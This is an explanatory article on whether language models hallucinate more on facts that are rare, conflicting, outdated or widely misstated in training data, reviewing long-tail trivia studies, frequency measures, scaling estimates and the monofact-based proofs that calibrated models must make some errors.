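# Language model hallucinations on topics with conflicting or incomplete training data

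## What the claim says and how hallucination is counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example. When asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

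According to a popular explanation, models invent facts most often where their training data, the text they learned from, is thin, contradictory, out of date or commonly wrong. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) list "ambiguous or conflicting data" among the causes in their research survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, point to fabricated, outdated and biased material in text gathered from the web. Lay users have much the same idea. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), twenty student comments blamed the training data. Half of these mentioned gaps in it, and one student supposed that people repeat a false claim until ChatGPT picks it up.

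The claim combines four conditions that may have different effects. A fact may be scarce, like a town councillor's birthday that appears in only one newspaper notice. Sources may contradict each other, as when two biographies of a singer give different birth years and later articles copy one or the other. A fact may have changed, as when a mayor lost office last spring but twelve years of online articles still describe them as mayor. Or many people may repeat a falsehood, such as the idea that humans use only a tenth of their brains.

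The conditions overlap (a fact about a new mayor is both recent and, for a while, scarce), but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Surveys tend to list them together even though some have much stronger support than others. For conflicting data, Lamba and colleagues give the example of dialogue models that contradict themselves after training on conversations of mixed quality. That is quite different from a model whose training data gives two birth years for the same singer.

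### From predicted text to false statements

Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, which may contain trillions of words, without labeling its sentences true or false. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a higher probability next time. Repeating this over the whole corpus produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant.

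A model therefore learns a fact as a tendency to predict certain words. In the training data, "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" so often that the model gives it nearly all the probability. Models spell correctly for a similar reason, since spelling follows patterns that recur in every document. OpenAI compares arbitrary facts to pets' birthdays, which a program could not learn to work out from any number of pet photographs because nothing in a photograph indicates the date. A model can learn such a fact only if it appears in the training data, and one appearance may not be enough.

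When a fact is rare in the training data, the model learns only a weak association. It has learned from thousands of biographies that a date follows "was born on", so it produces one even when it has little basis for choosing among the 365 possibilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, proves that a calibrated base model, one whose probabilities match how often statements are true, must make some such errors even if its training data contains no false sentences. The monofact rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, gives a rough lower bound on their rate.

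An association can also be strong in one direction and weak in the other. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that one model recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but struggled with the same fact when the lesser-known Raul came first. The models generally did better with a frequent name as the subject and a rare name as the object than with the reverse. When both names were frequent, the difference was not statistically significant.

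When documents conflict, the model splits its probability between their answers. Suppose 70 documents give the singer's birth year as 1931 and 30 give 1934, and the model reproduces these proportions. If the chatbot draws its words at random according to their probabilities, about three answers in ten will be 1934. If it always takes the most likely word, it will answer 1931 every time. So whether a split produces false answers depends on which year is right and on how the chatbot picks its words. The model invents neither year, since both appear in its training data, which is one reason to doubt that conflict works the way scarcity does.

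When a fact changes, the outdated answer may still be more common in the training data. If five thousand articles name the old mayor and forty name the new one, the model will give the old name unless it has also learned to take account of dates. If the election came after the developers stopped collecting text, the training data will have no articles naming the new mayor. The model learns a widespread falsehood as firmly as it learns a correct answer like "Paris", because the falsehood appears just as often.

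How far do such counts actually steer a model? *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets up a simple version. The corpus contains keys, such as names, and things that occur together with them, which the paper terms tasks. The prior weight of a pairing is a product of two shares:

π(k, t) = π(k) · π(t | k)

Here π(k) is the key's share of all key occurrences, and π(t | k) is the share of that key's pairings that involve the task t. A key that makes up 2% of occurrences and appears with the task half the time gets a weight of 1%. When a model has to choose between two candidates, it can pick the one whose pairing has the larger weight even though the evidence in the question favours the other.

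*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the idea by further training existing models on sentences about 50 pairs of invented people. The experiment held the number of sentences per person fixed and varied only how often each person appeared with a given institution. This alone could shift which person in a pair a model later preferred. The result is causal, but it concerns extra training on fictional people, not the models' original training on web text.

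### Which falsehoods count

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement that a model gives as fact. But *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), compares a model's output with its training data and input rather than with the world. For example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, though by late 2024 the right answer was Paris. *HalluLens* counts this as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It also exempts controversial statements if something in the training data supports them.

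Under that definition, the outdated answer about the mayor, the myth about the brain and both of the singer's birth years would not count as hallucinations, so the claim would lose most of its content. The broader definition covers all four conditions. It is also easier for outsiders to apply, because they can check a statement against the world but seldom against a corpus that a company keeps secret. Zhang and colleagues use a still broader definition that includes statements nobody can verify.

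### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Most tests of the claim are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. If the model could look up the mayor's name with a search tool, its score would reflect the search engine as much as the training data.

Tests differ more in what they let a model do when it is unsure. The test by He and colleagues forced an answer, accepting only "yes" or "no" (in another version, "true" or "false"). Other tests let the model abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, instructs the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A wrong reply mostly reflects missing or mistaken knowledge when an answer is forced, but when the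 model may abstain, it also reflects the model's readiness to answer anyway, which depends on how developers trained it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help a model's score. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

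Once abstention is possible, there is more than one way to express the wrong answers as a share. The error rate divides them by all the questions asked. The guessing rate divides them by the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
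| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 6% | 10% |

Model A fails to answer 40 questions correctly and gives a false answer to 30 of those, or 75%. Model B fails to answer 60 correctly and gives a false answer to 6 of those, or 10%. Model A gives more correct answers but also more false ones, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Artificial Analysis publishes the guessing rate under the name "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues define it as i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers and a the number of abstentions. The name is easy to misread. A rate of 75% means that the model answered incorrectly on three in four of the questions it did not get fully right, not that three in four of all its answers are false. A low rate also does not show that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a small model,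 has one of the lowest rates, 8%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version.

Bang and colleagues instead divide the wrong answers by the number of questions attempted, which gives Model A 33% and Model B 13%. Their results show how much the measures can differ. GPT-4o got 45% of its attempts wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 48% wrong. But GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and the Llama model declined 83%, so their wrong answers come to about 43% and 8% of all questions.

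The choice of measure can also change which topic ranks worse. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about famous films and gets 80 right and 16 wrong, abstaining on 4. On 100 questions about village churches, it gets 20 right and 24 wrong, abstaining on 56. The error rate is higher for churches (24% against 16%), as the claim predicts. But the guessing rate, which could be cited against the claim, is higher for films (80% against 30%), because the model gave a wrong answer to 16 of the 20 film questions it didn't get right and to 24 of the 80 such church questions.

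Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models declined to answer more often when asked about obscure Wikipedia subjects. The largest Llama model they tested, with 405 billion parameters, was wrong in a fairly steady share of its attempts, whether the subject was obscure or well known. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong more often on obscure subjects.

### Estimating what a model has read

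Testing the effect of scarcity directly would require counting how often the training text states each fact, which hardly anyone outside the companies can do. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque areas. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed its indicators. Companies that release models for anyone to run may still disclose little, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models but averaged 30.

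Researchers therefore use stand-ins, and each measures something slightly different from training text. Wikipedia page views count readers. Search hits count pages on today's web, which has changed since developers copied it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses citations by other scholars to estimate how often text mentions a paper. Bang and colleagues use harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a Wikipedia page from the others.

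A poor proxy for how often a concept appears in training data can hide a real effect of frequency on hallucination. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) counted medical concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and found almost no link between frequency and hallucination. Frequency may matter little for medical codes, or discharge summaries may be a bad guide to the models' training data, since hospitals do not post them on the web.

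The best substitute is a corpus that anyone can search. The research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo models together with Dolma, an 11-terabyte pretraining corpus. He and colleagues built a compressed index of Dolma, searched it for all the recorded names of each person or place, and added up the matches. Earlier researchers had estimated frequencies from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and similar sources. He and colleagues object that these sources give only a partial view because they typically make up less than 10% of the training data. Counting in the corpus itself seems fairly robust. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that counts over whole documents nearly agreed with counts over the batches of text that an OLMo model received in training.

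Even when the training corpus is open, how much frequency seems to matter depends on which mentions researchers count. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) correlated document counts from OLMo 3's training text with how faithfully a simple linear formula reproduces the model's handling of a given type of fact. The correlation was only 0.14 for documents that mention the subject, compared with 0.57 for those that mention the object and 0.46 for those that mention both.

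Comparisons between whole topics are even less precise. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models fabricated references least often in AI research and most often in structural engineering. It attributed the order to each field's presumed coverage in the training data, but did not measure that coverage. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of questions and model answers in Arabic, hallucination rates are 49.7% for Islamic knowledge, 47.5% for geography, 46.4% for science and 35.3% for history. Knowing a question's domain helps little in predicting whether the answer is false, since Cramér's V for the association between the two is only 0.112 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

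Topics also differ in how hard their questions are. If one set asks for the century of a battle and another asks for the population of a town to the nearest thousand, the second subject will look worse covered regardless of what the training data contains. The way test makers select questions can add to the problem. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models and filtered them to keep the test hard, which may have removed the easy questions that would have shown that models had learned a subject well. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

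## Trivia questions and the number of documents behind them

Most later work on scarcity builds on a study by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of a set of trivia questions, they counted how many documents in a model's pretraining corpus could have provided the answer. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear rarely in a corpus.

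Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text looking for statements of a fact, so the researchers used a simpler measure, the relevant document count. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", this is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To recognise different ways of writing a name, they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text with entries in a database. It took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora.

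A document can mention both names without stating the fact. A guide to Florence's museums, for example, might mention Dante but not his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues therefore picked 300 questions and read one randomly chosen "relevant" document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the remaining 40% were no help. A question with ten "relevant" documents may therefore have only three or four that give the answer.

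Even so, this count predicts accuracy better than simpler ones. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also correlates with accuracy over all questions, but not among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both names.

The largest model tested was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). On the TriviaQA question set, its accuracy rose from 25% for questions with 10 relevant documents in the training data to above 55% for questions with 10,000. The trend was similar for smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on a different corpus, and on a second question set, Natural Questions.

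The models had no way to abstain. Each prompt gave four example questions with answers and then a new question, and the model continued the pattern. BLOOM-176B's error rate fell from 75% to below 45%, but the experiment could not show whether a model free to say "I don't know" would have guessed. The scoring was also strict, since an answer had to exactly match one on a list.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using the answers of people who had worked on Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question, and the researchers graded one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores reflect reading rather than memory. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend as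 the people when given a passage containing the answer. Questions about rare facts may be easier to answer from a text because they tend to be simple and the Wikipedia pages are shorter.

### Taking the documents away

Rare and common facts might still differ in some way nobody had checked, so Kandpal and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. Then they picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest.

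The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference there.

This supports a causal reading because both models answered the same questions, so any odd wording or obscurity was the same for both, while the text they learned from differed. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Looking only at questions whose documents were deleted does not remove this disadvantage, although a slight general loss could hardly explain such a large drop. The experiment also compared all of a question's documents with none of them, so it is better evidence that the documents matter than of how much each extra one helps.

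If a model lacks a fact, a model trained on a different corpus would often lack it too. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by relevant document count in each of their five corpora and compared the rankings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The lowest were between Wikipedia and two of the larger corpora. Although different teams had collected the corpora in different ways, a question with few relevant documents in one usually had few in the others.

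Two companies that share no data can therefore end up with models that fail on the same topics. If someone doubts a chatbot's answer about a village church, asking another chatbot is not a very independent check. The second model may also lack the fact, though it may invent a different answer.

### Page views and real users' questions

At about the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, estimated scarcity from the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which are easier to collect than document counts. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on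 popular subjects, but only slightly better on obscure ones.

Popularity mattered more for some kinds of fact than for others. When asked which country a place was in, the models did well whether the place was famous or obscure, apparently because its name often reveals the country. Having few documents on a topic reduces accuracy most when nothing in the question hints at the answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model. With one paragraph from Wikipedia, a GPT-Neo model of only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. But on 10% of all questions, GPT-3 was right without the paragraph and wrong with it. The paragraph contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 42% overall. The best results came from using retrieval only for obscure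 subjects, since the model could already answer questions about popular ones.

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took about 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things from real chatbot conversations and asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each. A program then split the paragraphs into single claims and checked each one against web pages. The models were less accurate on the 52% of names that had no Wikipedia page.

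Scarce training data may not explain that whole gap. Command R and Command R+, two models that searched the web before answering, also did worse on names without Wikipedia pages. If the web has little about a subject, the checking program also has less evidence to use, and it counts a claim as false when it finds no support. In a hand check of three models' results, between 19% and 27% of the claims the program had flagged were not mistakes.

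The models also differed by domain. Mistral-7B, a small model, got 86% of its claims about computing right but only 59% of its claims about people. For GPT-4o the figures were 94% and 88%. Claude 3 Haiku did better on people (94%) than on any other large domain. It also abstained most often, writing about only 73% of the names, and the score ignores abstentions. Its score on people may be high partly because it skipped the ones it had learned least about.

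Zhao and colleagues also give a rare measure of conflict between sources. They examined 119 claims by the Command R models that the program had flagged, and traced about 18% to contradictions on the web. For instance, one page called a Microsoft researcher an assistant managing director and another called her a deputy managing director. But these models had received web pages along with the question, so the figure measures conflict between retrieved documents and is not evidence that conflicting training data makes a model invent facts.

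### When the effect of frequency appears

The models in those three studies are now old, but more recent research on open corpora confirms that frequency matters and adds detail about when it starts to matter during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved versions of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, the researchers counted the documents in the model's training corpus, Dolma, that mention both the subject and the answer.

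The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the model's chance of recalling it was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps. It rose to 0.95 by step 30,000, when the model had processed about 125 billion tokens, and was still 0.93 at step 400,000. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly improved after that, although training continued to step 400,000. The model learned the common facts early, and more training on the same kind of text did little to help it recall the rest.

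Correlations that high describe averages over many facts, and frequency predicts recall of a single fact much less reliably. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would recall an English fact if at least 108 documents mentioned both names. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

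Counts in one language can also mislead. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts whose counts fell below the best threshold for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This transfer occurred mainly for certain kinds of facts involving names.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled Wikipedia's mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones such as "the team" or "his hometown" that a search for a name would miss. They then trained 12 small models on the text. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer correlated with accuracy more closely than the number that mention only one of them, and more closely than page views. This favours Kandpal and colleagues' way of counting over PopQA's.

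Their results also show that repetition does not guarantee learning. Gottesman and colleagues compared versions saved during training and found that their largest model learned about 8% of the facts seen 1 to 10 times, but lost about 5% of those seen more than 1,000 times. The model was more likely to know a very frequent fact if the passages named both things outright instead of using pronouns or descriptions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a research survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), gives the common explanation that rare facts are fragile because they adjust the model's parameters only occasionally, and later adjustments from more common text can overwrite them.

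*NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar effect of frequency in nanochat, a model trained on the open corpus FineWeb-Edu. The model was over twice as accurate when more than 50 documents supported the answer as when one to five did. Accuracy also generally rose with frequency when the model received a supporting passage. Kandpal and colleagues saw a different result when they supplied the right paragraph, so it is unclear whether retrieval removes the effect entirely.

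Counting strings of words is less useful. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from questions and answers appeared in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, and found that the counts alone were weak and noisy predictors of hallucination. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. In the open model Pythia-12B, accuracy depended more on how often the corpus mentioned a person or thing under any name than on how often it used the particular name in the question.

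### How far larger models have shrunk the long tail

Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about curing the problem with larger models. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of its parameter count. They extended the line and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong specialised system. (The paper's introduction mentions a smaller number, 10¹⁵.)

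Model size has continued to matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Among 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. A model's release date made no detectable difference once Li accounted for size. Newer small models may reason better than older ones, but they do not seem to recall obscure facts any better.

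The relationship between model size and score is weaker for individual models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

The largest models now know many obscure facts that earlier models did not, but they still miss many others. Li's sixth tier consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, got wrong but Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of them correctly. On the seventh tier, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also got wrong, the leading models answered only about 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

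Refusals and wrong answers both score zero, so these scores do not measure how often the models hallucinate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Li thinks the newer model scored lower mostly because it refuses more often, not because it has less knowledge.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one equation. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate and relevant the references were. As a proxy for a topic's frequency in the training data, they used the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 of the models, they fitted this equation:

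quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and γ is a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Model size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation in quality. This relationship is a correlation, and the researchers could not see the training data.

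The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues use the equation to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, and probably more if it had DeepSeek's design. That is about 30 times DeepSeek's size, but the earlier estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters was 20,000 times as large.

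The two estimates are for different tasks, so the ratio between them does not measure progress. Part of the difference may come from the shape of the curve each estimate assumes. Kandpal and colleagues extended a straight line from models that still got most rare questions wrong. Li and Smith and colleagues both use S-shaped curves, in which accuracy rises slowly at first and then much faster. If BLOOM was still on the slow part, a straight line would greatly overestimate the distance to the goal. The leading models' corpora are secret, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by repeating the original document count.

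A model that answers wrongly may have learned the fact but be unable to produce it when asked, whereas the original estimate also treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model had not learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If it was right in most of eight attempts at either task, they counted the fact as stored. Then they asked about the fact in four different ways without that text, and counted it as recalled only if the model was mostly right on all four.

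GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But when it had to answer immediately, it recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed. Letting the model "think" (write out intermediate text before answering) raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 points for the popular ones. Li found a larger gain with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score on the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4% with thinking.

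Evidence from open corpora gives some support to the idea that models store more than they can readily recall. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models on things that appear only once in the corpus, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. A model with 7 billion parameters got 54% right and one with 32 billion got 68%. The models could often recognise the right answer but could not reliably produce it themselves.

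A large model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may therefore have learned the fact but failed to recall it, and more thinking or a better prompt could fix this without new training data. It is unclear how often this is true of facts outside Wikipedia, because even the least-read Wikipedia page is an organised account of its subject, and about half of the names that Zhao and colleagues collected from real conversations had no page.

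## Facts that appear only once in the training data

The trivia experiments measured how often models get rare facts wrong. Other researchers have tried to prove a minimum rate for such errors, starting with facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Birthdays and the chance of meeting something new

Birthdays are the standard example because they follow no pattern, so memorising ten thousand of them doesn't help a model guess the next. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

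Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. Another of their examples is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Their proof covers only arbitrary facts, not systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen it because the answer follows from a rule.

A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact it has never seen, so it matters how common such facts are. Good-Turing estimation provides an estimate from the training data. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist has trapped 100 moths, and 12 of them are the only member of their species in the trap. The method puts the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species at 12%. This is because any of the 100 moths could equally well have arrived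 last, and the last arrival would have been a new species only if it was one of those 12.

Kalai and Vempala define the monofact rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training statements. If 2,000 of 10,000 training statements contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, the rate is 20%. About one in five new statements from the same sources should contain a fact that is not in the training data.

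The monofact rate is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. Suppose a training set has 10,000 statements, of which 2,000 each state a fact that appears nowhere else and 8,000 repeat 500 well-known facts. The monofact rate is 20%, although 80% of the distinct facts (2,000 of 2,500) appear only once.

Even a corpus the size of the web can contain facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala argue that public meeting notes and ordinary posts are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats, and that developers delete duplicate documents before training. In many collections, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

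### Why a calibrated model makes things up

The argument also uses the idea of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. This is a modest standard, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it. Kalai and Vempala group together the statements that a language model produces with about the same probability, counting different wordings of a fact as one statement. The model is calibrated if the average frequency of those statements in real text matches that probability. Old programs that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word but wrote mostly gibberish.

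Suppose a calibrated model is trained on the 10,000 statements. About a fifth of new text from the same sources would contain unseen facts, so the model must assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

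Kalai and Vempala turn this argument into a bound. For a training set of n statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term accounts for chance in which statements ended up in the training data. With 10,000 statements, it is 7 percentage points, so even for a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is 13%. With 100 million statements, the term is negligible.

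The term with the 300 is tiny for sandwiches, because the possible false combinations of person, food, place and day are almost endless. For birthdays, the term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The 2024 bound therefore guarantees nothing for birthdays, the example people usually use to explain it. A later version fixes this.

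The proof assumes that each document states at most one arbitrary fact, that everything in the training data is true, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes that documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, that the model writes freely rather than answering a question, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true once training is over.

That last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for subjects with some structure. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more monofacts made more correct discoveries. In chemistry, known compounds make some unseen formulas more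 plausible than others, so part of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements goes to true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that if half of the plausible candidates are true, the model can expect one discovery for every falsehood among them.

Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. They describe a program that memorises every fact in the training data. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the monofact rate, and otherwise repeats a memorised fact. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

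The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how much is missing from it. The theorem does not imply that a model will get those particular facts wrong, although it is often misread that way. The program remembers every fact it has seen once, and all its false statements are about things it has not seen.

Calibration matters in the proof only because it forces the model to produce unseen statements, meaning ones that were not in its training data. *Innovation* (2026) does not assume calibration and starts from how often a model produces such statements. If 10% of a model's output is unseen statements and only one in a million unseen statements is true, nearly all of that 10% will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

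### Judging whether a statement is valid

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The bound is

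err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid");
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors, with the threshold set at 1/|E|;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

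The terms come from a short calculation. Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them more than a tenth of the time.

Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text. Then the model gives a tenth of its probability, give or take δ, to rejected statements. The valid ones among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must belong to errors. Valid statements and errors each make up half of the test, so each kind of mistake counts only half in err_iiv, which is why the formula multiplies err_iiv by 2.

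A question about a person's birthday has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 incorrect ones, so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of the test items must therefore produce errors at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

Kalai and colleagues then apply this to arbitrary facts and recover a bound based on the monofact rate, which they call the singleton rate. The bound covers models that answer questions and training data in which the answer is sometimes "I don't know." Suppose 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once. A calibrated base model must then give a wrong date at least about 19% of the time, and the best such model would do so about 20% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the margin for chance variation grows to 90 percentage points, so the bound no longer guarantees any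 minimum error rate, though 20% is still a reasonable estimate.

The general inequality also covers errors that are not caused by scarce data. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. It must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses more of the sentence would do better.

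Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training makes adjustments of this kind. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after further training.

### What the proofs leave out

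Both proofs assume training data without errors. This strengthens their explanation of how scarce data leads to hallucination, since they show that a model would still invent birthdays if all its training data were true. It also means they don't directly address conflicting data.

In the birthday version, each question has one right answer, and the training data always gives either that answer or "I don't know", so it doesn't cover the singer with two published birth years. The monofact rate would not detect the conflict either. Many documents give each year, so nothing about the singer's birth appears only once, and the case would look safe.

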